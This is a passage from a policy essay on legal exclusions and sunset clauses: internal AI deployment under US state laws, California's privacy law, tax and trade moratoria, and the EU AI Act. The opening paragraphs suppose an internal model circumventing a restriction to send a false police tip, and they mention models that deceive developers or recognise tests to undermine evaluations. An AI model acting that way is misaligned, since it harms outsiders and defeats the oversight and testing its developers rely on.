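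Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards than released ones. Kwon and Casper report that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other models, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions. The internal copy can therefore be more dangerous than the released one, even if both come from the same training.

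Suppose such a model, during an internal test with internet access, works around a restriction and sends a false tip to a police website. The three state laws would probably not require the company to report it. They define a critical safety incident as one that involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A tip that the police discard does not meet that definition. The states do ask whether an incident was associated with internal use, but only for incidents serious enough to report. For accidents of this kind, lowering the reporting threshold would matter more than starting the rules earlier.

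A state office would also find it hard to check what a company does report. The quarterly summaries do not have to include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no way to verify them independently under California's or New York's law.

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but none requires them to let evaluators test their internal models. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "deeper, white-box access", meaning access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers, because a model that recognises a test can undermine the result. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in wider access.

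The Illinois auditors will see a company's documents to check whether it complies with the law, but they don't have to test its models. The state laws don't require companies to give outsiders any more access than this.

### The case against wider coverage

Developers have good reasons to keep internal models secret. A model that does valuable research may be worth more to a competitor or a foreign government than anything on sale, and a thief could use a report about its abilities to decide what to look for. The business groups that opposed SB 53 warned that disclosure could make people less safe unless the state office had very strong protection. Confidential reporting meets much of this objection, and bank and nuclear regulators routinely handle sensitive information, but each additional office that holds the reports is another place they could be stolen from.

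The cost is easier to defend. Under California's fiscal analysis, the Office of Emergency Services would spend perhaps a few million dollars a year on its new work. Companies' costs are harder to estimate, but the framework and internal-use duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, several of which already published safety frameworks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report at release and reporting critical safety incidents. Requiring developers to reassess a model after every change would be much more expensive, and could produce more reports than regulators can read.

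Defining "use" is the hardest part. An engineer who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug may be testing it, working with it or both. A company may move gradually from occasional experiments to complete reliance without making any decision that could legally count as deployment. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a model does, such as work that the company depends on, or on the total computing power the model uses in operation. They concede that regulators could not easily verify what a model does, and that computing power might be a poor measure of risk.

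There is also a safety argument for lighter rules on internal use, which is one way developers find faults before the public encounters them. If staff had to wait until the company had met every release requirement, the company would lose some of this early warning, or would call the same use "testing" to avoid the rule. This is a reason to set different duties for internal use, such as confidential reports and limits on what the model may access, but not to exempt it entirely, because a model with access to its developer's servers can cause harm that a customer's copy could not.

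### Whether silence hardens

California made a fresh decision about whether its rules should begin at release. Its legislators changed the provisions on internal use while business groups objected to them. The result in Europe is less clear. Lawmakers could have used the Digital Omnibus to state whether the AI Act covers internal models, but they do not appear to have done so.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to California, New York and Illinois. The template includes both the narrow definition of "deploy" and the internal-use duties that partly make up for it. If California had written only the definition, New York and Illinois might well have copied the gap in coverage of internal use.

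A new justification for keeping internal models out of view is beginning to appear. Product law starts at the sale because most of the danger to outsiders begins then, but the business groups objected to quarterly reports on grounds of secrecy and security, which would apply even if the models were dangerous. This is only partly a sign of hardening, because the groups opposed particular reports and did not claim that internal use lies outside the proper scope of AI law.

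Companies have quickly gained a stake in using their own models internally, but there is little evidence that this stake depends on internal use being unregulated. Anthropic supported SB 53 while using its models heavily. That could change if a future law required a company to pause internal research while regulators examined a model, since the delay would set it back against competitors.

So this boundary has hardened less than most of the written exclusions. One reason is that no ministry had asked for internal deployment to be left out, whereas France and its allies could block an AI Act that covered national security, and the Pentagon can keep cyber operations out of its own directive. The state legislatures also had clear authority over private companies, and because they were writing new laws, they could add a paragraph without repealing anything.

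It also helped that several developers had already set thresholds for models that could automate AI research, which made it hard to argue that the subject was impossible to regulate. Agreement was easier because a confidential summary every three months is a small concession compared with testing an army's software or opening an intelligence agency's systems to inspection. The boundary might have been much harder to move if legislators had tried to require approval before internal use.

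The written parts of the rules have changed least. China's written exemption for models that the public cannot use is still in place. In the three American states, the definition of "deploy" still determines when the public learns about a model. California has ordered its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the order does not cover "deploy".

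## 1998 to 2026: exclusions written to expire

California's annual review of SB 53's definitions can recommend changes, but the definitions stay the same unless the legislature acts. A sunset clause instead ends a rule or exclusion on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it, so the burden falls on those who want to keep it.

None of the main exclusions covered so far had an end date, but California set one for an exclusion in its privacy law. The outcome affects how the state can regulate hiring software.

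### California dates its employee exclusion

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave consumers rights over the data businesses hold about them, including the rights to see it and have it deleted. It defined a "consumer" as any California resident. Read literally, that included a company's staff and job applicants.

Ed Chau, the Assembly member who had written the act, proposed to exclude employees with a bill called AB 25. The bill at first removed them from the definition of "consumer" with no end date. The case for the bill rested on principle. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 25* (2019), the act's rights would apply whenever a person's "employee hat" was off. Chau gave the example of an employee accused of sexual harassment who demands that the company delete the complaints. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group whose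 ballot initiative had prompted the act, accepted the aim and objected mainly that the word "agent" made the exclusion too wide.

Unions opposed the bill because they were worried about surveillance at work, and their late opposition nearly defeated it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Employers May Catch Temporary Break On Impending California Privacy Law* (2019). In July 2019 they dropped their opposition in exchange for an end date of 1 January 2021. Business groups agreed to work with them on workplace privacy during that time, in return for extending or removing the date. Chau's report on the bill described the year as time to draft a "more narrowly tailored response", according to IAPP's *Employers receive last-minute reprieve from the most onerous CCPA compliance obligations* (2019).

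So the end date was the expedient part of this bargain, while the exclusion itself had a principled defence from the start. The exclusion was also not quite complete, because the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 25* (2019) still required employers to tell staff what kinds of data they collected and still allowed staff to sue over data breaches.

A companion bill, AB 1355, created a one-year exclusion for data about business contacts, such as a supplier's sales staff. The two exclusions then moved together:

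| Measure | End date it set or proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AB 25 and AB 1355, signed 11 October 2019 | 1 January 2021 | Took effect |
| AB 1281, signed 29 September 2020 | 1 January 2022, but only if Proposition 24 failed | Never needed |
| Proposition 24, approved by voters in November 2020 | 1 January 2023 | Took effect |
| AB 2891, introduced February 2022 | 2026 | Failed |
| AB 2871, introduced February 2022 | None (indefinite) | Failed |
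| AB 1102, amended August 2022 | 1 January 2025 | Failed |

A fourth bill, SB 1454, also failed in 2022, according to *California Legislature Declines to Extend the CCPA's HR and B2B Exemptions* (2022), by the law firm Cooley. The legislature adjourned on 31 August, and both exclusions lapsed on 1 January 2023 without a vote to end them.

### Why the last extension failed

One obstacle was that Proposition 24 was an initiative, a law that voters pass directly. California's constitution lets the legislature amend an initiative without another popular vote only as far as the initiative's text allows. Proposition 24 allowed amendments consistent with its purposes, and one purpose set out in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020) was to extend the two exclusions "until January 1, 2023". Privacy World's *CCPA CPRA Proposed Amendments Would Extend HR and B2B Data Exemptions* (2022)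 considered it almost certain that privacy advocates would challenge a longer extension in court.

The same passage of the initiative called for protecting employees' privacy while taking account of how they differ from consumers. That left some room for special rules on workers, and the drafters of AB 1102 tried to use it. Their bill paired the extension with limits on employers of more than 100 people. According to Hunton's *California Legislation Proposes Extending CCPA Exemptions for HR and B2B Data* (2022), it would have barred those employers from monitoring off-duty workers away from the premises, with some exceptions, and from collecting data solely to identify union organisers. *HR and B-to-B Data Compliance Deadline Looming* (Friel, Dull and Massachi, 2022) describes the new protections as an answer to the constitutional doubt.

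The bill also contained a new argument for the exclusion. According to Orrick's *Temporary exemptions under CCPA/CPRA for human resource and business-to-business data* (2022), the bill stated that Proposition 24 had recognised various consumer rights as unsuited to employment. That is a generous reading, because the initiative extended the exclusion by only two years. If the bill had passed, it would have hardened the exclusion by describing a temporary compromise in California law as a settled judgement about employment.

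The other obstacle was political. Unions, privacy advocates and businesses tried and failed to reach a deal in 2022, according to the CHRO Association's *HR Data in the Crosshairs* (2022). It is not clear who refused. The legal doubt probably made a deal harder, since opponents of the exclusion could expect to win by waiting. AB 1102's compromise also came late, about two weeks before the session closed.

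The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel at large companies, expected the lapse to weaken employers' bargaining position. That was reasonable, because employers now need a new law to restore the exclusion, whereas until 2023 they needed an extension to keep it.

But the end date did not lead to the tailored rules on workplace surveillance that it was meant to encourage. Similar proposals were still before the legislature in 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1898* (2026), one bill would require employers to give workers 90 days' notice before deploying an AI tool that monitors them or helps make decisions about their jobs. Unions and the California Chamber of Commerce have taken opposite sides on this kind of legislation too.

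### The same exclusion without a date

When California's exclusions lapsed, four other states had general privacy laws taking effect during 2023: Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Utah. As Friel and colleagues pointed out, none of these laws covers data about employees or business contacts. Their definitions of "consumer" leave out people acting in a commercial or employment context, much as Chau's first draft did, and these exclusions have no end date. Texas, Oregon and most of the other states that legislated later used similar definitions.

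EU data protection law has long covered employees, and California now applies an act with "consumer" in its title to them as well. Excluding employees from consumer privacy laws is therefore not a natural boundary, though it is easy to mistake for one because a consumer law is presumably about consumers.

Of the comparisons here, California and Virginia come closest to testing what an end date does, but the two states differ in other ways. California has stronger unions, and its voters set the final date in a form that legislators could not easily change. The date probably still mattered, because without it the unions would have had to pass a repeal over the Chamber of Commerce's opposition. Their difficulty in passing workplace privacy bills since then suggests that they might well have failed.

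### What the lapse means for hiring software

Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. The rules apply to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in "significant" decisions about people, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Under the rules as adopted, these duties begin on 1 January 2027.

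Suppose a retail chain uses the same program to score job applicants in Sacramento and in Richmond, Virginia, and rejects the lowest scorers without anyone looking at their applications. From January, the company must tell the Sacramento applicant beforehand that it uses the program for this purpose. If she asks, it must also explain how the program works and how it affected the decision. She may also be able to opt out, but many employers could use an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

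Virginia's privacy law also lets consumers opt out of some automated profiling, including for decisions about "employment opportunities". But a job applicant is probably acting in an employment context, in which case the Richmond applicant isn't a "consumer" and can't use the right. Colorado's definition of "consumer" expressly excludes job applicants. Anti-discrimination law protects both applicants, but it doesn't normally entitle either to an explanation of the score.

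Other states can regulate hiring software through separate laws, and some have, but such laws are hard to pass and keep. Colorado enacted one in 2024 and postponed it the next year, before its main duties had begun. Virginia's governor vetoed one in 2025. California's regulator needed no new statute to cover hiring because the exclusion had already expired. If AB 2871 had made the exclusion indefinite, the privacy act would have given job applicants little more than a notice about data collection and the right to sue over breaches. The regulator could not have extended its rules on automated decisions to applicants.

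The California rules also have a large gap. An employer can avoid the duties on automated decisions by having a recruiter review the program's output, provided the recruiter understands it and has authority to decide differently. The exclusion's lapse allowed regulation of hiring under the privacy act but did not determine how strict the rules would be.

### A temporary tax ban becomes permanent

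The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped American states and cities from taxing internet access for three years. It resembles an exclusion from a safety rule in that it put one activity outside sales taxes that might otherwise have applied. A grandfather clause let places that already taxed access before October 1998 continue (Stupak, 2015, *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*). Supporters argued at the time that thousands of local taxes could stunt a young industry.

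Congress extended the ban on taxing internet access eight times, according to Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016). It let the ban lapse in November 2003, then restored it retroactively about a year later. On 24 February 2016, President Obama signed a trade law that made the ban permanent. That law also phased out the older state taxes, according to Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* (2016), so the permanent ban was broader than the temporary one.

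The end dates gave Congress repeated chances to ask whether the internet still needed this help, but it could hardly have answered that question in the last few renewals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015) lists three extensions in late 2015, one of which lasted 11 days. Congress put the first and third into large spending bills, which members could not reject over internet taxes without also holding up government funding.

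The interests were also lopsided. Internet companies and their customers would have noticed a new tax at once. States had more to lose in total, but most of that was money they had never collected. In *State Implications of a Permanent Internet Tax Freedom Act*, Mazerov (2016) estimated that six states with existing taxes would lose about $500 million a year, while 39 others and the District of Columbia would permanently give up about $6.5 billion a year in potential revenue. These estimates come from a critic of the permanent ban, but the contrast between actual and potential revenue helps explain why resistance was weak.

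This case shows that an exclusion can harden even when it has an end date. By 2016 the internet was no longer a young industry, and supporters of untaxed access relied more on the argument that it kept access affordable. That is a good argument, but it differs from the one for a three-year pause.

### The trade moratorium runs out

Also in 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed temporarily not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. This moratorium covered software, films and other products that people download instead of importing on a disc. Members renewed it about ten times over nearly three decades, usually extending it until their next ministerial conference.

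The renewals had begun to look automatic, even though India, South Africa and others had complained for years that the moratorium cost developing countries revenue. In 2024 ministers agreed that it would expire at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and ended early on 30 March 2026 without an agreement. The moratorium expired for the first time, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

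Members mostly disagreed about how long an extension should be. The United States first wanted a permanent one, and the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied for one too, as Icso (2026) wrote for the chamber. Brazil would accept about two years. A draft compromise proposed five years with a review after four, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

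The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) stated that 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) blamed the deadlock on Washington's refusal to accept a short renewal. Both accounts may be accurate, because the WTO decides by consensus and either side could have ended the dispute by giving way.

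Ministers sent the draft to Geneva for more talks, with a meeting of the WTO's General Council planned for May. In July, IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) still described the moratorium as unrenewed. Meanwhile, a group of countries has decided to bring into force its own e-commerce agreement, which bans these duties, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*.

The lapse has a limited effect because it only allows countries to charge duties on downloads. Each government would still have to create its own, and many have promised not to in separate trade agreements. Even so, the case qualifies the lesson of the internet tax ban, because about ten renewals did not make the moratorium permanent. Its strongest supporters may have lost it by holding out for too much.

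### Dates in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains some temporary exclusions, but its exclusion for military and national security uses has no end date. Article 111 gives certain systems and models already in use more time to comply, or lets them stay outside the rules.

The most politically sensitive of these exclusions concerns the EU's large migration and policing databases. They include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted people. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have exempted AI components of these databases that were in service before a cut-off date, unless a later change to the databases' own laws led to a significant redesign. The exemption had no end date, so a system that nobody redesigned could have stayed outside the Act forever.

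In the final Act, components of the EU's own databases that are in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, and the Act's bans apply to them in the meantime. Negotiators were thus able to turn a permanent exclusion in a security-related field into a temporary one. This was easier than setting an end date for the national security exclusion would have been, because nobody could argue that the EU lacked authority over its own databases.

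General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their models quickly, so few of the older ones may still be in wide use by then, and the deadline matters little.

If a company put a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, on the market before the duties for such systems began, those duties don't apply to it unless the company significantly changes its design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030, so a private employer can keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely.

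### The Digital Omnibus moves the dates

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The official reasons are plausible. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and so was the setting up of national authorities to supervise them. Starting on time would have raised costs while companies had little guidance on how to comply. The Commission first proposed that the rules start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

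Lawmakers justified the 16-month delay by pointing to late standards, but it may permanently exempt systems launched in that period. Systems are exempt if they predate the high-risk duties, so postponing the duties also postponed the cut-off for exemption. Under a recital, a company that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit before the cut-off can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool first sold in November 2026 would have had to comply under the original timetable. Now it can stay exempt for as long as its design doesn't significantly change.

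Modern AI products change often, so many suppliers will lose the exemption when they update their software. But the rule also gives suppliers a reason to delay major redesigns, including ones that would make their products safer.

Lawmakers did not change the 2030 deadline for the migration and police databases. AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output as artificial, and the Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do this, two months less than the Commission had asked for.

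The delay to the high-risk duties is only indirect evidence about sunset clauses, because it changed the date the duties start, which is not strictly the date an exclusion ends. Both kinds of date create the same pressure, though, because duties will begin on a known day unless their opponents win a postponement. The postponement at least required lawmakers to give their reasons in public. In the same package, they gave no reasons for keeping the exclusion of military and national security uses, since nothing obliged them to discuss it.

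A power with an end date can also continue by default. The Commission's power under the Omnibus to limit the Act's duties for certain products lasts five years, then renews for another five each time unless Parliament or the Council objects. Opponents therefore have to organise to stop it, just as they would if it had no end date.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | If nobody acts | Who gains from renewal | Renewals | Position in December 2026 |
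|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, employee and business-contact data | Exclusion ends | Employers and other businesses | One that took effect | Ended 1 January 2023 |
| US ban on internet access taxes | Ban ends | Internet companies and their customers | Eight | Permanent since 2016 |
| WTO moratorium on digital duties | Moratorium ends | Exporters of software and media, and their customers | About ten | Lapsed March 2026, with no renewal reported by July |
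| AI Act, migration and police databases | Exclusion ends | The agencies and governments that run them | None | Due to end 31 December 2030 |
| AI Act, older general-purpose models | Exclusion ends | Their developers | None | Due to end 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, older high-risk systems in private use | Exclusion continues | Suppliers and users | Cut-off moved once | No end date while the design is unchanged |
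| AI Act, start of high-risk duties | Duties begin | Suppliers and users | One postponement | Due to begin December 2027 and August 2028 |

Only the first three cases have run long enough to have an outcome. California's exclusion and the WTO moratorium lapsed, while the US tax ban became permanent. These outcomes show that an exclusion with an end date can either lapse or become permanent, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often each happens. These cases are also well known because people fought over them. An exclusion that expired quietly, or that lawmakers renewed every few years without comment, would be much harder to find.

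The most important difference seems to be how hard each exclusion was to renew. Congress could renew the tax ban by majority vote and attach it to a bill that had to pass. California's legislators faced a possible court challenge and a dispute between unions and employers. At the WTO, a single determined member could block renewal. This explanation fits all three cases, but it is usually possible to find one that fits so few. The strength of the losing side would fit nearly as well, since California's unions were organised and the revenue the American states lost was mostly hypothetical.

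On either explanation, the 2030 deadline for the EU's migration and police databases looks vulnerable. An extension would need Parliament's agreement and a qualified majority in the Council, where the governments that use the databases vote. If the systems aren't ready in 2030, those governments will have a practical reason to ask for more time, and they can cite the Omnibus as a precedent.

The cases are less useful as a guide to defence and intelligence, because no ministry with a veto backed California's employee exclusion or the internet tax ban. A government that insisted on excluding national security "at all costs", as France did, might refuse any end date. If it accepted one, renewals could become as routine as they were for the American tax ban.

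## How drafters can mark an exclusion as provisional

An exclusion is provisional if its text makes it temporary or requires someone to justify it again. Drafters can write one in at least eight ways, and a government that refuses any end date for its defence exclusion might still accept a sentence explaining the exclusion. This section illustrates each way with an imaginary AI Testing Act, whose clause 4 exempts systems used for national defence.

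### Putting the exclusion's meaning on record

Drafters can most easily mark an exclusion as provisional by recording the reason for it. Parliament could add that clause 4 excludes defence systems "because the government has not decided which ministry should supervise them". If a minister later defended the clause on grounds of secrecy, anyone could see that the argument was new.

Recording a reason for an exclusion fails if the drafters don't hold that reason. Few negotiators want to write in a statute that they ran out of time, but a more respectable, false reason makes the exclusion look more considered than giving no reason would. Drafters can instead name the question they left open, which is honest and less embarrassing than admitting they ran out of time.

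Drafters can also add a statement that the exclusion does not imply that defence systems are safe or need no rules. A court would then find it harder to treat clause 4 as parliament's settled view. Drafters elsewhere who consider copying the clause would also see the caveat, though they could leave it out of their own version. The statement imposes no duty or deadline, so it could easily become boilerplate.

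### Leaving less outside the rule

Clause 4 defines its exemption by sector, covering whatever the armed forces use for defence. An exemption defined by function might cover only systems that select or attack targets in military operations, leaving recruitment software under the Act. Contractors would find it harder to build a business on the exemption, because moving work into a defence subsidiary doesn't change what the software does.

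A functional boundary needs someone other than the user who can challenge how a model is classified, because one model can do several jobs and the user usually decides which one determines the classification. Lawmakers can also weaken the boundary later, as Congress did with the payroll exception in the US definition of a national security system.

Drafters can also keep some minimum duties for an excluded field. The army might be exempt from the Act's testing and publication rules but still have to report accidents to an official with security clearance. Clause 4 would then be only a partial exclusion. Parliament would have evidence about the field at the next revision, so the exclusion would be less likely to survive without debate. But the army would decide what counts as an accident, and defenders of the exclusion could use a weak duty to claim that the field already has rules.

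### Ending the exclusion

The Act could order the defence minister to write separate testing regulations and state that clause 4 expires on the day they take effect. Companies would know that rules were coming, so they would have less reason to design products and contracts that assume there are none. South Korea's science minister mentioned separate legislation when parliament excluded defence from its AI law, but the law does not make the exclusion depend on that legislation.

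The obvious risk is that the special rules are never written, often because the people who have to write them benefit from the gap. Setting a final date helps. Drafters can also apply the general rules until special ones replace them, as the Korean campaigners Chang, Lee and colleagues wanted. The exclusion should then last only while the special rules are in force. That condition would have prevented the gap that opened when NSPM-11 cancelled the framework for national security AI.

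A sunset clause would end clause 4 on, say, 1 January 2030. This makes it harder for the exclusion to survive without argument, because somebody has to propose a renewal and win a vote. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) use "sunset clauses" to cover both automatic expiry and expiry that depends on a positive or negative decision by the legislature. The difference matters, because the date does little if the exclusion continues unless parliament objects. Even automatic expiry can fail when lawmakers put the renewal into a large bill that has to pass, as Congress did with the ban on internet access taxes.

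A review clause would instead require the auditor general to report by a set date on whether clause 4 is still justified. Naming the reviewer makes clear who is responsible if the report is late, and a reviewer with no stake in the answer is more likely to produce a serious report. A review clause also makes it harder for clause 4 to survive without anyone arguing for it, but the effect is weaker because parliament can ignore the report.

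Finally, clause 4 could lapse, or its review could begin, after a measurable event, such as an army system killing someone by mistake or a model passing a specified test of autonomous hacking. A trigger handles drift best because it responds to changes in the field that a fixed date can't anticipate. But the people who would lose the exclusion may also be the ones who run the test or report the accident, and a test written for this year's models may soon measure nothing useful. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave, and finds them more complex than fixed dates. An outside body should decide when the condition has been met, and the clause should include a final date in case it never is.

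### Why the default matters most

Under a sunset clause, inaction ends the exclusion. Under a review clause, inaction preserves it.

Suppose ten parliaments have identical exclusions that come up for reconsideration this year. Seven are too busy to vote, two vote to keep the exclusion, and one votes to end it. Nine exclusions survive if the laws have review clauses, but only two survive if they have sunset clauses, even though the legislators' opinions are the same in both cases.

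In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argued that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in this default, but that the difference is important because legislating is so difficult. Blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. When the first US Congress debated whether an import tax should have an end date, Elbridge Gerry warned that without one, the president or a single house could block repeal. The president or a single house can likewise block the repeal of a permanent exclusion, but can end a temporary one by refusing to renew it.

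Gersen also gives a formula for what a law is worth to those who benefit, and it applies equally well to an exclusion. Let *v* be the exclusion's value to a contractor each year, and let δ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives a year later. A permanent exclusion is worth

*v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9, that comes to 10*v*. An exclusion that lasts five years and then certainly ends is worth *v*(1 − 0.9⁵)/(1 − 0.9), or about 4.1*v*. The contractor should be willing to spend less than half as much to get it, and has less reason to reorganise its business around it. This slows the growth of interests that depend on the exclusion, and such growth is another sign of hardening.

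The advantage shrinks if the contractor expects renewal and disappears if renewal is certain. A distant expiration date is also weak, because Gersen expects interest groups to treat a ten-year term much like a permanent one in its early years.

### How temporary laws have worked in practice

The best evidence on renewal comes from Israel. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) summarises research on the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of those studied had expired, contrary to the common assumption that lawmakers nearly always renew them. But some laws expire because they have done their job, so this finding doesn't show how often lawmakers give up a law that somebody still wants.

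The US Congress has let some temporary provisions lapse and renewed others. As Gersen recounts, it let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make the ban permanent. It renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and counterterrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks.

A provisional exclusion may also be renewed with little thought. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) cites two sets of case studies in which governments often extended temporary counterterrorism measures without further deliberation. When such measures ended, it was often because of outside political events.

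In 2016, Motsenok and colleagues ran three survey experiments asking samples of Jewish Israelis whether the security agency should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating terrorism suspects. The first experiment, with 1,206 respondents, varied how long the policy would last and how long it had already been in force. Respondents were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one. Across the experiments, they were also more willing to approve a temporary policy when the researchers presented it as a compromise. If lawmakers react the same way, an exclusion will start to feel normal even if it has an end date.

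Underhill and Ayres (2022) note in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that earlier research on the US Congress found bills with sunset provisions, or end dates, more likely to pass. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law with no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or one that depended on an evaluation. The laws concerned drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, and had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more favourable to conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more favourable to liberal ones.

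These experiments tested members of the public, not professional negotiators. They also concerned temporary laws, where a sunset reassures people who oppose the law. A sunset on an exclusion instead reassures people who want the field regulated, and it gives less to whoever asked for the exclusion.

An end date doesn't produce evidence by itself. Kysar (2011) argued that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, found that poor design limits what anyone can learn from rules that governments adopt as experiments. A drafter who wants a useful debate about clause 4 in 2030 needs to decide now what the army must record, which is the best reason to combine a sunset with minimum duties.

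According to Gersen, half of American states passed sunset laws after 1976, mostly to force periodic reviews of government agencies, but enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews were costly and the benefits uncertain. Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws*, written by a co-author of the 2025 study it summarises, is more favourable. Using about 60 years of state data, the study associated the adoption of sunsets with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is hard to believe as the effect of a review procedure, and the estimate became much smaller when the researchers excluded poorly matched states. Their recommendation that lawmakers vote on each renewal and avoid automatic extensions is more persuasive.

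### What happens to review clauses

British ministers have a legal duty to review many regulations within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a watchdog that checks the government's assessments of regulation, reported on these reviews in *Is regulation working as intended* (2021). It found that departments had completed 72% of required reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but less than 40% in the following two years, partly because of the pandemic.

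Publicity has helped somewhat. After RPC began tracking the backlog in 2025, the number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April to 47 in December. But RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) found that the number was still 47 in May 2026. The environment department had cut its backlog from ten to one, while the energy department had missed two deadlines it set for itself. One of the energy department's overdue reviews, listed in *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), is of an exclusion. It concerns the Nuclear Installations (Excepted Matter) Regulations 2017, which help define what nuclear material falls outside Britain's special liability rules.

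SMF, a British think tank, attributes the poor record to the lack of a penalty and to politicians' reluctance to expose past mistakes. It reports that Australian departments complete nearly all their required reviews on time, because the prime minister gives the reviews priority and the government names departments that are late. Britain now names late departments too, with mixed results, so political backing probably matters as much as embarrassment.

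### The AI Act's review article as a model

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act is a fairly strong review clause. It makes the European Commission responsible for the reviews and requires it to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years thereafter, it must also report on specific questions, such as whether the Act should cover new high-risk areas. An evaluation of the whole Act is due a year later.

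The Commission missed the first deadline for its annual review, August 2025. In March 2026 it expected to finish in April, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By then, lawmakers and governments were already pressing for the ban on sexual deepfakes that the Digital Omnibus later added. The Portuguese government's digital portal announced the finished report on 5 June in *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026).

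A more basic problem with using Article 112 of the EU AI Act as a model is that it doesn't list the exclusions among the subjects the Commission must review. Lawmakers could add one item to the 2028 list: "whether the exclusions in Article 2 remain justified, and for what reasons". France and its allies could still keep the military exclusion, but the Commission would have to explain publicly why it should stay or go.

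The Act's rule on the Commission's self-renewing powers is closer to a sunset clause. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission must report on these powers at least nine months before their first five-year term ends, and Parliament or the Council can stop the renewal by objecting at least three months before the end. This timetable would suit a temporary exclusion well if both institutions had to approve the extension.

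### The 2012 cyber exclusion, redrafted

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons excluded cyber systems in a single phrase. The table illustrates how its drafters could have made the same exclusion provisional, using wording that nobody proposed at the time.

| Clause | Illustrative wording | Device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until clause 6 or 7 ends this exclusion, only clauses 2 to 9 of this directive apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations. | The exclusion |
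| 2 | The department has not agreed how to define these systems or who should review them, and does not wish to delay rules for other weapons. | Recorded reason |
| 3 | This exclusion implies no judgement that these systems are safe or that existing rules are enough. | Statement of no judgement |
| 4 | The exclusion covers software that acts through computer networks. It does not cover software that directs a weapon's physical force. | Boundary by function |
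| 5 | Operators must be able to shut down an excluded system. They must tell the under secretary for policy within 30 days if it acts on a target they did not intend. Reports may be classified. | Minimum duties |
| 6 | The exclusion ends when a separate directive on these systems takes effect, if that directive covers testing, human control and senior approval. | Named separate rule |
| 7 | Otherwise it ends on 21 November 2015. This directive's testing and design rules then apply, but not its senior review. The deputy secretary may postpone the date twice, by a year each time, and must give Congress written reasons. | Sunset clause |
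| 8 | By 21 May 2015 the under secretary for policy must report to the deputy secretary on whether the exclusion is still justified, using the reports under clause 5. | Review with a named owner |
| 9 | While the exclusion lasts, the under secretary must make a new report within 90 days if a program in a government test finds and exploits an unknown software flaw without human help. | Capability trigger |

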